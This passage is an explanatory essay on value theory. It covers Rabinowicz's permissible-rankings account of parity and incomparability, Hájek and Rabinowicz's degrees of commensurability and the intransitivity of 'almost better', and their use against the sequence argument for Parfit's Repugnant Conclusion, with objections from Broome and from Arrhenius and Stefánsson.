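The $600 discount case conflicts with the usual definition of "better" in terms of "at least as good as". Australia with $600 off is at least as good as South America, since everyone must either prefer it or be indifferent, but South America is not at least as good as the discounted Australia. The usual definition would make the discounted Australia better, even though nobody is required to prefer it, so Rabinowicz gives up the definition. He also rejects the result that such a pair is on a par, as it would be in Chang's model, because the relation is plainly asymmetric.

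Rabinowicz claims only that all fifteen types are logically possible. Further conditions on K would exclude some of them. If no permissible ranking may contain a gap, this excludes types 8 to 15. If all permissible rankings must also agree about every pair, only better, worse and equally good remain, as on the traditional view.

Other conditions concern what K must contain, given what else is in it. Perhaps whenever preferring either of two items is permissible, indifference between them must be too, which would remove types 6 and 8. The trips meet this condition because the admissible weights form an unbroken range that includes 0.5, where the totals are equal. But the philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell offered Rabinowicz a counterexample. Someone familiar with both analytic and continental philosophy may reasonably prefer either, but it seems irrational to be indifferent between them. Another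 possible condition is that a gap must be permissible whenever opposite preferences are, which would remove types 6 and 7. Together, the two conditions would limit parity to type 9, where every stance is permissible.

Incomparability is the hardest of the named relations to illustrate. Trivial cases include a person and a state of affairs, or Mozart and Michelangelo compared as scientists. The only serious example Rabinowicz found is Sophie's Choice, in which a mother must choose which of her two children to save. Arguably, she should neither prefer to save one over the other nor be indifferent. But he suspects that these attitudes are forbidden for moral reasons, not because they fail to fit their objects.

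### Why better is transitive

The definitions for single pairs could be stated without K. We could simply record which stances are permissible toward each pair. But then nothing would follow about how the verdicts on different pairs fit together. Because the members of K are whole rankings, the model can prove that betterness is transitive:

1. Suppose that x is better than y and y is better than z.
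2. Take any ranking in K. By the definition of "better", it puts x above y and y above z.
3. The ranking is transitive, so it puts x at least as high as z.
4. It cannot also put z at least as high as x. If it did, z would be at least as high as y, by transitivity again, and step 2 excludes this.
5. So the ranking puts x above z. Since it could have been any ranking in K, every ranking in K does so, and x is better than z.

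The same method shows that equally good items are interchangeable. If two trips are tied in every permissible ranking, anything above one in a given ranking is also above the other. So whatever is better than one is better than the other, which is step 4 of the small-improvement argument. Parity is not transitive, because the rankings that put y above z may differ from those that put x above y.

The proof makes the transitivity of "better" depend on the transitivity of permissible preferences. In this framework, anyone who denies that "better" is transitive, as the philosopher Larry Temkin does, must hold that some intransitive preferences are permissible. But many philosophers regard the transitivity of "better" as a conceptual truth, like that of "longer", and it is much less clear that the meaning of a word rules out intransitive preferences. Rabinowicz admitted in 2008 that this was a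 weakness in his proposal.

### From choosing to favouring

The weakness came from how Rabinowicz understood preference at the time. Following Gert, he treated it as a disposition to choose one item over another, though he counted only dispositions to make reasoned choices. A traveller might be disposed to choose Australia over South America, South America over Iceland, and Iceland over Australia. Such a cycle is possible, though it may be irrational, so the transitivity of "better" rested on a requirement of rationality.

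In a 2011 paper subtitled "Old Wine in New Barrels", Rabinowicz adds three problems that arise from tying preference to choice. First, incomparability becomes elusive, because it is hard to see why anyone would be required to lack a disposition to make a reasoned choice between two items. Second, someone who judges two trips to be on a par, yet is disposed by reasons to choose the one to Australia, seems to regard the reasons for that trip as stronger while denying that it is better. Third, many of the things we compare, such as Mozart and Haydn, are not objects of choice, although we can choose which of them to listen to.

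Admissible weights partly answer the worry about reasons, because a traveller can find the reasons for Australia stronger on one weighting while accepting that another weighting is also admissible. To deal with all four problems, Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value Relations Revisited*, replaces the single attitude to a pair of items with a separate attitude of favouring towards each item. Favouring comes in degrees, and to prefer x to y is to favour x more than y.

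Formally, an assignment f gives each item x a degree of favouring f(x). The degrees need not be numbers, but "greater than" must be transitive and asymmetric among them. Each assignment then determines a ranking:

A person weakly prefers x to y if and only if f(x) is greater than f(y) or f(x) = f(y).

If neither degree is greater and the two are not equal, the person has a gap. Rabinowicz thinks this can happen when we favour two things in very different ways. We may admire both Mother Teresa and Isaac Newton, but our admiration for each is so different in kind that we cannot say whom we admire more. The class F of permissible assignments generates the class K of permissible rankings, and all the definitions of value relations stay the same.

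On this reading, preferences are transitive because of what "greater" means. If a traveller favours Australia more than South America and South America more than Iceland, they must also favour Australia more than Iceland. Hájek and Rabinowicz likewise note that this reading makes the transitivity of preference analytic. It also makes incomparability easier to understand, since two items may call for kinds of favouring that have no common measure, and it allows us to favour Mozart without choosing him.

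After this change, a traveller could still be disposed to choose in a circle, but those dispositions would no longer count as preferences, so what is wrong with them needs a separate explanation. Another problem is that the appeal to incommensurable degrees explains one kind of incommensurability by another, although Rabinowicz can reply that differences between admiring and liking are familiar from experience.

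Unlike Gert's intervals, F can rule out particular combinations of strengths. We can require that every assignment in F give discounted Australia a higher degree than full-price Australia, even if both degrees vary widely across assignments.

F contains more information than K. If degrees are numbers, one traveller might favour Australia to degree 18 and South America to degree 16, while another might favour them to degrees 180 and 1. Both rank Australia first, and K records only the order. Rabinowicz chooses to ignore the additional information because none of the fifteen relations depends on it.

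### What parity leaves out

The table of fifteen relations discards information as well, because it records only whether a stance is permissible, not how many rankings contain it. Suppose the permissible rankings of three trips, from best to worst, are Australia, South America, Iceland; Australia, Iceland, South America; and Iceland, South America, Australia. If we swap Australia and South America in all three, the number of rankings that place Australia above South America falls from two to one. Yet both before and after the swap, every pair of trips is of type 6, in which it is permissible to prefer either item but not to be indifferent or undecided.

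The weighted scores give a more extreme case. At full price, Australia scores higher over half of the admissible range of weights and South America over the other half. With $590 off, Australia scores higher whenever the weight on wildlife is above about 0.303, which covers about 99% of the range. But the few permissible rankings that give wildlife less weight still put South America first, so the two trips are on a par, as they were at full price.

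## Counting how far the rankings agree: Hájek and Rabinowicz's degrees of commensurability

The $590 discount brings the permissible rankings close to agreement without ending parity, and Hájek and Rabinowicz want a theory of value to register the change. They keep the class of permissible rankings and count its members. In the simplest version the class is finite, and each ranking is complete and has no ties. The degree to which A approximates being better than B is then the share of rankings that put A above B:

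share of A over B = (permissible rankings with A above B) ÷ (all permissible rankings)

A share of 1 means A is better than B, and a share of 0 means it is worse. If the share is close to 1 but below it, A is **almost better** than B. The two items are still incommensurable, but only to a small degree.

Hájek and Rabinowicz introduce the idea by asking whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Neither answer seems right. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, who arguably lacked Bach's range, and easier again to favour him over Schumann, who was less original than Chopin. Einstein plainly beats Salieri, who is portrayed as a mediocre composer in the film *Amadeus*. Einstein may beat each successive composer on a larger share of the admissible ways of weighing scientific against musical achievement, until that share reaches 1.

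Hájek and Rabinowicz use "almost better" as a technical term, not as an analysis of ordinary usage. It is meant to explain a familiar state of mind, in which we strongly favour one option but hesitate slightly because someone could reasonably weigh things differently. They also suspect that many supposed examples of "better" are really examples of "almost better" in which we have overlooked a few differing rankings.

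Relaxing the definition so that A counts as better whenever its share of permissible rankings is high enough would conflict with the fitting-attitude analysis. On that analysis, we ought to prefer whatever is better, but we are not required to prefer A if even one permissible ranking places it lower. The relaxed definition would also make "better" non-transitive.

### Agreement, equality and size

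Two items can also be nearly commensurable because they are nearly equally good. Hájek and Rabinowicz think this is why Bach and Mozart are more commensurable than Bach and Einstein. If we allow ties, the rankings of a pair divide into three shares: those that favour the first item, those that favour the second, and those that rank the two equally. Overall agreement is high when any one share is close to 1.

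Overall agreement is harder to measure in the middle of the scale, and Hájek and Rabinowicz give no formula for it. Suppose that half the rankings place Australia higher and half place South America higher. For a different pair, a third of the rankings place the first item higher, a third place the second higher, and a third rank them equally. If we measure agreement by the largest share, the first pair has more agreement, 1/2 against 1/3. But we could also draw two rankings at random and score their disagreement as 2 if they are opposed, 1 if only one of them has a tie, and 0 otherwise. The average is then 1 for the first pair and 8/9 for the second, so the second pair has more agreement. The three shares are clear for pairs like these, but "more commensurable" has no settled meaning until we choose a measure.

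These numbers don't measure how much better one item is than another. The Australian trip with $1 off has a share of 1 over the same trip at full price, because everyone ought to prefer it, if only slightly. Each full-price trip has a share of one half over the other, yet a traveller who gives wildlife a weight of 0.7 prefers Australia by 1.2 points, as much as a $600 discount would add. A share of 0.99 is like a 99% chance that one person is taller than another, which doesn't measure the difference in their heights.

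### A series of near-improvements that ends lower

"Better" is transitive in the permissible-rankings model, but "almost better" is not. Hájek and Rabinowicz show this with three permissible rankings of four options, shown here with the highest option at the top.

| Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

Option 2 is above option 1 in rankings 1 and 2, option 3 is above option 2 in rankings 1 and 3, and option 4 is above option 3 in rankings 2 and 3. If two thirds of the rankings is enough for "almost better", each option is almost better than the one before it. But option 1 is above option 4 in all three rankings, so option 4 is simply worse than option 1.

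An interpretation from Hájek and Rabinowicz, adapted here to trips, can make the rankings look less contrived. Let option 1 be a week in a grand hotel, option 2 two weeks in a good hotel, option 3 a month in a plain guesthouse and option 4 two months in a tent. Suppose that every permissible ranking draws a line below which accommodation is unacceptable, and that no extra time makes up for crossing it. Between options on the same side of the line, a longer stay outweighs a small loss of comfort. Ranking 1 draws the line between the guesthouse and the tent, ranking 2 between the good hotel and the guesthouse, and ranking 3 between the two hotels. Each step down in comfort crosses the line in only one ranking, but every ranking has the line somewhere between the grand hotel and the tent. Hájek and Rabinowicz use the same structure to resist an argument in population ethics.

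A demanding reader may say that two thirds is nowhere near "almost all". The example extends to any number of options n from four upwards:

1. Rank the first n − 1 options in reverse order, from n − 1 at the top down to 1.
2. Move the top option to the bottom to get the next ranking, and repeat until there are n − 1 rankings.
3. In every ranking, insert option n immediately below option 1.

Each option is now above its predecessor in all but one of the n − 1 rankings, a share of (n − 2)/(n − 1). With 101 options there are 100 rankings, and each option is above its predecessor in 99 of them, a share of 0.99. Option 1 is still above option 101 in all 100.

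### How fast agreement can run out

A simple bound explains these cases. Suppose B is above A in a share p of the rankings, and C is above B in a share q.

1. A share 1 − p of the rankings lacks the first preference, and a share 1 − q lacks the second.
2. If no ranking lacks both, the two groups together make up 2 − p − q of the total, and they cannot make up more.
3. So at least p + q − 1 of the rankings put B above A and C above B.
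4. Each ranking is transitive, so all of these put C above A.

Shares of p and q for two steps therefore guarantee a share of only p + q − 1 for the combined step. In the four-option example, the guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and then to 0, and the actual share falls with it because a different ranking is the exception at each step. If the same ranking were the exception every time, the actual share would stay at 2/3.

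The bound also shows how long a misleading series has to be. With a share of 0.99 at each step, k steps guarantee at least 1 − 0.01k. The last option cannot be worse than the first in fewer than 100 steps, and the first cannot even draw level with it in fewer than 50. Someone who treats "almost better" as "better" over three or four such steps runs little risk. (The lottery paradox about belief has the same arithmetic.)

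Without option 4, the three rankings are the standard example of Condorcet's voting paradox. Three voters rank the options 3-2-1, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2. Majorities prefer 3 to 2, 2 to 1, and 1 to 3, although no single voter has circular preferences. Adding option 4 just below option 1 in every ranking extends the cycle, since a majority prefers 4 to 3 and all three voters prefer 1 to 4. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest thinking of the permissible rankings as a jury, perhaps inside one conflicted person's head. A jury that divides two to one should conclude only that one option is almost better than the other, and then its verdicts no longer conflict.

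Many sets of rankings never produce a cycle. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that majority verdicts are transitive if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged along a line so that, in each ranking, they get worse the further they are from the favourite on either side. The threshold rankings are not single-peaked. In ranking 2, the trips get better up to the good hotel, drop sharply at the guesthouse and then improve again with the tent. In *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Hedden finds this shape strange and thinks a single peak is more natural in the population case. Perhaps the trips also get better for a while and then steadily worse as the stays get longer and the accommodation gets worse, and reasonable travellers differ only about where the peak is. In that case "almost better" is transitive. Whether it is transitive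 therefore depends on which rankings are permissible, and the possibility of a cycle does not show that any actual class of values contains one.

### Why counting is not enough

The simple share has a serious defect, which is that adding an irrelevant option can change it. Suppose we compare only the two full-price trips, and both orders are permissible. Australia's share over South America is 1/2. Now add the discounted Australian trip to the domain, and suppose that the only requirement is to rank it above the full-price one. Three rankings are permissible:

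- Discounted Australia, Australia, South America
- Discounted Australia, South America, Australia
- South America, discounted Australia, Australia

Full-price Australia is above South America in only one of the three rankings, so its share has dropped to 1/3, even though neither full-price trip has changed. The discounted trip can go above or below South America in the ranking that favoured South America, so that ranking has become two, while the ranking that favoured Australia is still one. With nine discounted versions, each cheaper than the last, the share would fall to 1/11.

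In *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, Gupta (2026) treats the three-item structure above as the basic case of a well-known conjecture. The conjecture is that, among all the complete rankings that extend a given incomplete one, some unranked pair always has shares between 1/3 and 2/3. Gupta verified it for every structure of up to 14 items. If the permissible rankings were always a class of this kind, the incommensurable pairs could not all be nearly commensurable, at least among that many items.

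Hedden found a related problem with the count. If it is arbitrary where travellers draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable accommodation, it may also be arbitrary how many lines they draw. Four trips have three gaps between them, and each gap may or may not contain a line, so there are eight patterns. We exclude the pattern with no lines because it would put the tent above the grand hotel, and every permissible ranking is supposed to agree that the tent is worse. Any given gap has a line in four of the remaining seven patterns, so each trip ranks below its predecessor in four of the seven rankings. By simple majority, each step is therefore almost a worsening, though the earlier count made it almost an improvement.

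Hájek and Rabinowicz already had a more general version of their model, in which some rankings can count more than others. They assign a weight to each set of permissible rankings. Weights are never negative, the set of all permissible rankings has a weight of 1, and the combined weight of two sets with no ranking in common is the sum of their weights. The share of A over B becomes the weight of the set of rankings that put A above B. Formally, this is a probability measure, but the weights represent how much consideration the rankings deserve, not uncertainty about which ranking is correct. How much consideration they deserve may depend on how reasonably they balance the relevant criteria.

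Weights can remove the problem of the irrelevant option. If the ranking that favoured South America had a weight of 1/2, we can split that weight between its two extensions, and Australia's share stays at 1/2. The model does not require this split, so someone who wants degrees to depend only on the two items compared has to add a requirement that enlarging the domain does not change the weight on either side of an existing comparison.

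### What a small discount does

We can now apply weights to the small-improvement argument. Suppose that rankings with 45% of the weight put Australia first whatever the discount, and rankings with another 45% put South America first whatever the discount. The remaining 10% is evenly split at full price, but a $100 discount on just one trip would move all of it to that trip. Australia's share is then 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 at full price and 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 with $100 off. If the agent also takes $100 off the South American trip, and the two discounts cancel out, Australia's share returns to 0.50.

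If the trips had been equally good, the same discount would have raised Australia's share to 1. The share moves further when more of the weight lies near the point of indifference. The original argument includes only the judgment that the discounted trip is still not better. The graded version adds that it is slightly closer to being better, which fits the sense that $100 counts for something even when it doesn't decide which trip is better.

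The same measure works when there are infinitely many rankings, as when every weight on wildlife between 0.3 and 0.7 is admissible. If we spread the measure evenly over that range, each $100 off the Australian trip adds about 0.083 to its share.

| Discount on the Australian trip | Australia's share over South America |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 |
| $100 | 0.58 |
| $300 | 0.75 |
| $590 | 0.99 |
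| $600 | 1, but the trips tie when wildlife has a weight of exactly 0.3 |
| Over $600 | 1, without exception |

At $600, the tie has zero weight because it occurs at a single point in a continuous range. Australia therefore has a share of 1 even though it is not better. A very demanding reader could reserve "almost better" for such cases. The bound then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the share stays at 1 from one step to the next, and a series of near-improvements can never end in a worsening.

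Read this way, "better or almost better" is transitive, but "almost better" alone is not. This slightly corrects Hájek and Rabinowicz, who say that "almost better" is transitive. Suppose every weight w from 0 to 1 is admissible and three options score 1, w and 0. The first is above the second except at w = 1, and the second is above the third except at w = 0. But the first is above the third at every weight, so it is better than the third, not almost better. Hájek and Rabinowicz also mention "better or almost better", and its transitivity is enough for their point. Their solution to the population puzzle needs a less demanding reading of "almost".

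### Ordinary weighing leaves little room for cycles

Near-improvements never add up to a worsening if trips differ in only two respects and we rank them by adding up weighted scores. As the weight on wildlife rises, the order of any two trips can reverse only once, so the weights that put one trip above another form a single stretch that reaches one end of the range. Suppose x is above y and y is above z, each over more than half of the total weight. The two stretches overlap, and x is above z throughout the overlap. The stretch where x is above z must also reach one end of the range, so it contains at least one of the first two stretches in full. The share of x over z is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two shares.

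Three respects are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose that Kenya scores 3 for wildlife, 1 for history and 2 for food, that Peru scores 2, 3 and 1, and that Japan scores 1, 2 and 3. Every way of dividing the weight among the three respects is admissible, and we spread the measure evenly over all of them. Kenya ranks above Peru whenever history has a weight below 1/3, which holds for 5/9 of the weightings. By the same calculation, Peru ranks above Japan on 5/9 of the weightings, and Japan ranks above Kenya on 5/9.

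No cycle of three can exceed this under an even spread. *Cycle-Free Cuts of Mutual Rank Probability Relations* (De Loof, De Baets and De Meyer, 2014) derives limits on how large all the shares in a cycle can be at once. It uses a theorem by Jeff Kahn and Yang Yu about points drawn evenly from a convex region, one that contains everything between any two of its points. Weighted scores meet this condition if the admissible weights form such a region. The limit is 5/9, or about 0.556, for three options and rises only to about 0.667 for thirteen. For an arbitrary class of rankings, a cycle of thirteen could have shares of 12/13, or about 0.92.

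The theorem also improves on the p + q − 1 bound. If two steps each have a share of 2/3, the combined step has a share of at least about 0.62, instead of 1/3. For three such steps, the minimum is about 0.59 instead of 0. So adding up evenly spread weights could not have produced the four trips that run from the grand hotel to the tent. That example needs something like a threshold, or a measure concentrated on a few selected rankings. Hájek and Rabinowicz can allow this, because they do not assume that the influence of one criterion is independent of how the items do on the others. But large failures of transitivity then depend on a more specific claim about value than the existence of several admissible weightings.

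Counting every complete ranking that extends an incomplete one gives a similar result, and majority cycles then require at least nine items. De Loof and colleagues checked structures of up to 13 items and found that every cycle included at least one majority of 0.509 or less. They also cite an earlier theorem that the relation is transitive for any number of items if the required share is at least about 0.78. Among structures of 14 items, Gupta found cycles in fewer than four of every 10,000.

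### Ties, gaps and comparing degrees

If the rankings contain ties, Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest counting each tie as half a preference, based on John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's measure of distance between rankings. The p + q − 1 bound still holds. But a pair of trips then scores 0.5 both when every ranking puts them level and when the rankings split evenly over which is better, so the share of ties has to be reported separately to distinguish agreement from disagreement.

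Hájek and Rabinowicz think it plausible that a gap, by contrast, should contribute nothing, although they leave the question to future research. On that view, if 60% of the weight favours Australia, 20% favours South America and 20% has a gap, the shares are 0.6 and 0.2. If every ranking leaves two items unranked, both shares are 0. The weight on gaps is then 1 minus the sum of the two shares.

Since each degree is a single number, any two degrees can be compared. Australia must be closer to being better than South America than Einstein is to being a greater genius than Bach, or less close, or exactly as close. This is surprising in a theory of incommensurability, and Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that it might not hold in a richer model that also records how strong the preferences are. Suppose that 90% of the weight favours Australia slightly and 10% favours South America strongly, while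 for another pair 80% favours the first option strongly and 20% favours the second slightly. Whether Australia or the first option in the other pair is closer to being better depends on how much agreement counts relative to strength, and that may not be fixed either.

### Where the weights come from

The result of an even spread depends on how we describe the weights, so an even spread is not a neutral choice. Australia beats South America at full price when wildlife matters more than history, and an even spread over the weight on wildlife gives Australia a share of 0.5. We could instead describe each weighting by its exchange rate, the weight on wildlife divided by the weight on history, which runs from 3/7 to 7/3. Australia wins whenever this rate is above 1, so an even spread over exchange rates gives it a share of 0.7, even though the permissible rankings are the same.

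Hájek and Rabinowicz "reverse-engineer" the weights from the value judgments we accept, choosing a measure that fits those judgments as closely as consistency allows rather than looking for a neutral one. They compare this to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis explained the truth of counterfactuals by the similarity between possible worlds, then used the counterfactuals we already accept to work out which similarities matter. His theory can still clarify how counterfactuals behave, and Hájek and Rabinowicz claim that theirs can do the same for commensurability.

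This reply is a reasonable defence of the model's logic, and the model still rules out some combinations of judgments because no measure fits them. Someone might judge that Australia has a share of 0.9 over South America, South America 0.9 over Iceland, and Australia only 0.7 over Iceland. The bound requires at least 0.8 for the last share, so at least one of these judgments has to change. Researchers who model choices as draws from a random ranking know the same condition in another form. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* states that the shares of x over y, y over z, and z over x must add up to between 1 and 2, and that for up to five options this is all that consistency requires. Larger sets need further conditions, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports doubts that anyone could find a tractable list that works for every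 number of options.

The reply is weaker if the weights are supposed to explain our judgments. If we assign Australia a share of 0.99 because we feel almost sure that it is better, the share cannot be independent evidence that we are right. Our judgments do not settle the weights either. Three trips each have a share of 0.5 over one another if all six possible rankings have equal weight, but also if two exactly opposite rankings split all the weight equally. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept this, and say that what matters is only what all the measures that fit our judgments have in common. But if several measures fit, a pair may have a range of shares instead of one. Some degrees could then be neither higher than, lower than nor equal to others, which is the problem that degrees were meant to refine.

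Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, regard the proposal as a step forward but ask how one should choose when one option is only almost better. They find it plausible that if all permissible rankings but one favour an option, we ought to choose it. A traveller offered $590 off the Australian trip may still permissibly prefer South America. If this traveller ought to book Australia anyway, then somewhere between a share of 0.50 and a share of 0.99 it becomes wrong to act on a preference that is still fitting, and the model does not specify where. If booking South America is permissible unless every permissible ranking favours Australia, the degree makes no difference to what anyone may do. Hájek and Rabinowicz could reply that when the weights track how reasonable each ranking is, a choice with a low share is less reasonable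 but not a mistake. They would then have to accept that some permissible choices are more reasonable than others, even though their definitions treat permissibility as all-or-nothing.

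## A test in population ethics: the sequence argument for the Repugnant Conclusion

Hájek and Rabinowicz developed the idea of "almost better" partly to solve a puzzle in population ethics, the field that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The puzzle concerns what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) imagines drab lives with nothing bad in them and little good beyond muzak and potatoes.

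Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept this conclusion. If an excellent life scores 100 and a life barely worth living scores 1, ten billion excellent lives add up to one trillion, and two trillion drab lives add up to twice as much. We could respond that total welfare is the wrong measure. But the sequence argument leads to the same conclusion without assuming that totals matter. Arrhenius and Stefánsson give it two premises:

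- Quantity: for any number of people at a positive level of welfare, and any slightly lower positive level, some larger number of people at the lower level would be better.
- Finite Fine-grainedness: a finite series of slight reductions leads from any level of welfare to any lower one.

The argument starts with ten billion people at welfare level 100. By Quantity, a large enough population at 99 is better, a still larger one at 98 is better than that, and after 99 steps we reach a vast population at 1. Since "better" is transitive, this last population is better than the first. Parfit called this the Continuum Argument, although it needs only finitely many steps.

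Temkin's way out is to deny that "better" is transitive. Parfit, Hájek and Rabinowicz all keep transitivity and reject Quantity.

### Parfit's imprecise equality

Parfit calls two things imprecisely equally good when neither is better, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. The two full-price trips fit this definition, with the discounted trip to Australia as the third thing. Parfit thinks that neighbouring populations in the sequence are imprecisely equally good. Because this relation, like parity, is not transitive, each population can be no worse than the one before even though the last is worse than the first.

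In his boldest statement of the view, no gain in numbers ever outweighs a slight loss of quality. Hájek and Rabinowicz object that this goes too far, because it would mean that things could not get better if everyone with an excellent life lost one second of pleasure and millions more people with excellent lives existed.

Parfit needs fewer exceptions. A single incommensurable step stops the argument from proving that the last population is better than the first. To say that the last is worse, he needs at least two, as Toby Handfield showed in 2014. Suppose that P and Q are incommensurable and every step except the one from P to Q is an improvement. Then P is at least as good as the first population, and the last population is at least as good as Q. If the first were better than the last, transitivity would make P better than Q, so they would not be incommensurable.

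Hájek and Rabinowicz accept the less radical version of this answer but object that Parfit explains neither why incommensurability arises at the steps where it does nor why people fail to notice it. When asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, people feel torn or have no view, and different people lean different ways. When they compare ten billion lives at 100 with far more lives at 99, most lean towards the larger population. If the two populations are incommensurable, it is puzzling that people's mistakes mostly go in one direction.

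### Steps that are only almost better

Degrees of commensurability can explain the direction of the mistakes. If nearly all permissible rankings put the larger population higher, the step is very close to an improvement, and people naturally take it for one. Hájek and Rabinowicz illustrate this with three permissible rankings of five populations, P1 to P5, each larger but lower in quality than the one before. Each ranking is listed with the highest-ranked population at the top.

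| Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P4 | P3 | P2 |
| P3 | P2 | P1 |
| P2 | P1 | P5 |
| P1 | P5 | P4 |
| P5 | P4 | P3 |

P2 is above P1 in every ranking, so it is better than P1. Each later population is above the one before it in two of the three rankings, so it is almost better if two thirds is enough. But the last population, P5, is below P1 in every ranking, so it is worse than P1. This is possible because "almost better" is not transitive.

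This account also predicts a slight unease at each step, which seems right. It works best for people who have several rankings in mind. Someone who had settled on ranking 2 would think the step from P3 to P4 makes things plainly worse, and Arrhenius and Stefánsson observe that very few people say this about any step. Hájek and Rabinowicz can reply that few of us have settled on a single ranking. Their account also needs the exceptions to be spread along the sequence. If a third of the rankings had their exception at the same step, we should expect noticeably more hesitation there.

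Arrhenius and Stefánsson point out that even if the account is right about value, someone could restate the argument in terms of which population to choose, where being almost better may be enough.

### Why every ranking needs a threshold

The exceptions come from thresholds, like the line between acceptable and unacceptable accommodation in the example of the hotels and the tent. Hájek and Rabinowicz's own example has four populations of lifelong music listeners, each larger than the last. The first listens to Bach, the second to Strauss, the third to the saxophonist Kenny G, and the fourth, which is huge, to the local army band. The threshold here is between music and muzak, and no gain in numbers can make up for crossing it. On every permissible ranking, the music gets worse along this sequence, and the rankings differ only in where muzak begins.

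| What counts as muzak | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| The army band | Kenny G, Strauss, Bach, army band |
| Kenny G and the army band | Strauss, Bach, army band, Kenny G |
| Everything except Bach | Bach, army band, Kenny G, Strauss |

Incommensurability therefore arises wherever a reasonable person could draw the line. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that real thresholds may occur where people lose something they cherish. For example, if people's connections with others gradually weaken, they may reach a point where they can no longer flourish.

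They also prove that thresholds are unavoidable if every permissible ranking is complete and transitive and the last population is worse than the first:

1. Take any permissible ranking. It places the last population below the first.
2. Make each population in the sequence so large that it ranks at least as high as the one before, if any population of its quality could.
3. Some population must still fail to rank as high as the one before it. Otherwise, by transitivity, the last would rank at least as high as the first.
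4. Since the ranking is complete, that population ranks lower than its predecessor. By step 2, so does every other population of the same quality, however large.

Rankings with gaps could avoid thresholds by leaving some neighbouring populations unranked whatever their sizes. But Hájek and Rabinowicz think such gaps would need explaining. If the gaps represent indecision between complete rankings, those rankings will need thresholds. Alternatively, a few permissible rankings could have no threshold and place the last population at least as high as the first. The last population would then be only almost worse than the first, which still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

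The thresholds also make the incommensurability last however large the next population is. With the trips, a discount of more than $600 removes the incommensurability by making Australia better. If populations were like this, a defender of the argument could remove the incommensurability at any step by adding people. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities in Value Block the Continuum Argument*, therefore requires the incommensurability to be "persistent". He concedes that persistence is highly atypical and may seem problematic, but permissible preferences can account for it. Someone who counts Strauss as muzak will prefer the Bach population however many Strauss listeners are added. If that preference is permissible, the Strauss population can become almost better than the Bach population but never better. Rabinowicz also concludes that Parfit should give up his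 Simple View, on which every life worth living is good in itself and makes the world in one way better.

### Broome's objection that incommensurability does no work

In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, Broome (2025) argues that resolving the puzzle does not require incommensurability. He reads Parfit's premise as saying that, for any population, there is some slightly lower quality of life at which a larger population would be better. This is weaker than Quantity, which covers every slight reduction. Under the weaker premise, the reductions can keep shrinking, so the sequence may never reach lives barely worth living.

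For example, suppose a population of *n* million people at quality of life *w* has the score *w* × *n*/(*n* + 1). One million people at 100 then score 50, two million at 80 score about 53, and four million at 70 score 56. For any population, there is a better one that is larger and slightly less well off. But a population's score is always lower than its quality of life, so no population with a quality of life of 50 or less can score higher than the first one. This ranking is complete and precise, and it implies that the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

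With Quantity as a premise, the argument is valid. Broome replies that Quantity loses its appeal once we see that the limit is possible. In the formula, once a sequence of improvements on the first population reaches 51, no number of people can make up for the fall to 50. He suspects that anyone drawn to Quantity is really responding to the weaker premise, which differs only in the order of the phrases "for any population" and "there is a reduction".

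Broome objects to Hájek and Rabinowicz that incommensurability can be persistent only where there is such a limit, and that the limit defeats the argument whether or not anything is incommensurable. He is right about the logic. In their example, each ranking taken alone already places the first population above the last. The variety of rankings adds an explanation of why the argument is tempting, and it lets us avoid picking one precise step at which adding people stops helping. Broome thinks such a step should cause no discomfort. His limit also makes thresholds easier to accept, because it depends on the starting population. If we start with two million people at 100 instead of one million, the limit in the formula rises from 50 to about 67. A threshold in Hájek and Rabinowicz's sense therefore need not mark a point at which life suddenly gets much worse.

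### Adding people and then equalising

Arrhenius and Stefánsson think that a different sequence makes a stronger case for the Repugnant Conclusion. It replaces Quantity with two premises:

- Dominance Addition: a population becomes better if everyone in it becomes better off and we also add people whose lives are worth living.
- Inequality Aversion: for any number of people at a high level and any lower level, there is some larger number of people at the lower level such that it would be better if everyone were instead at any given level in between.

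Parfit had discussed a numerical version of this argument. World A contains N people at welfare level 100. In the world he calls Raised A Plus, N people are at 101 and a million times as many are at 95. World B has as many people as Raised A Plus, all at 99. Dominance Addition implies that Raised A Plus is better than A, and Inequality Aversion implies that B is better than Raised A Plus if the group at 95 is large enough. So B is better than A, and repeating the two steps eventually leads to a world where everyone's life is barely worth living.

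Arrhenius and Stefánsson doubt that Hájek and Rabinowicz could plausibly reject Inequality Aversion, so they suppose that the two would reject Dominance Addition instead. Some permissible ranking would then place A above Raised A Plus, presumably because Raised A Plus is unequal. This ranking would have to give equality enormous weight, since we can make the number of people who gain, and the number we add, as large as we like. Such a weight leads to trouble in a second set of cases, to which we can give these numbers:

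| Population | Members |
| --- | --- |
| First | 1 million people at 10 |
| Second | 1 million people at 14 and 1 million at 20 |
| Third | 2 million people at 12 |

1. If equality can matter that much, some permissible ranking places the first population above the second, because only the second is unequal. So the second is not better than the first.
2. The third population is at least as good as the first. It has more people, all of them are better off, and it is just as equal.
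3. If the second were better than the third, it would also be better than the first, by transitivity. By step 1, it is not.
4. So the second population is not better than the third.

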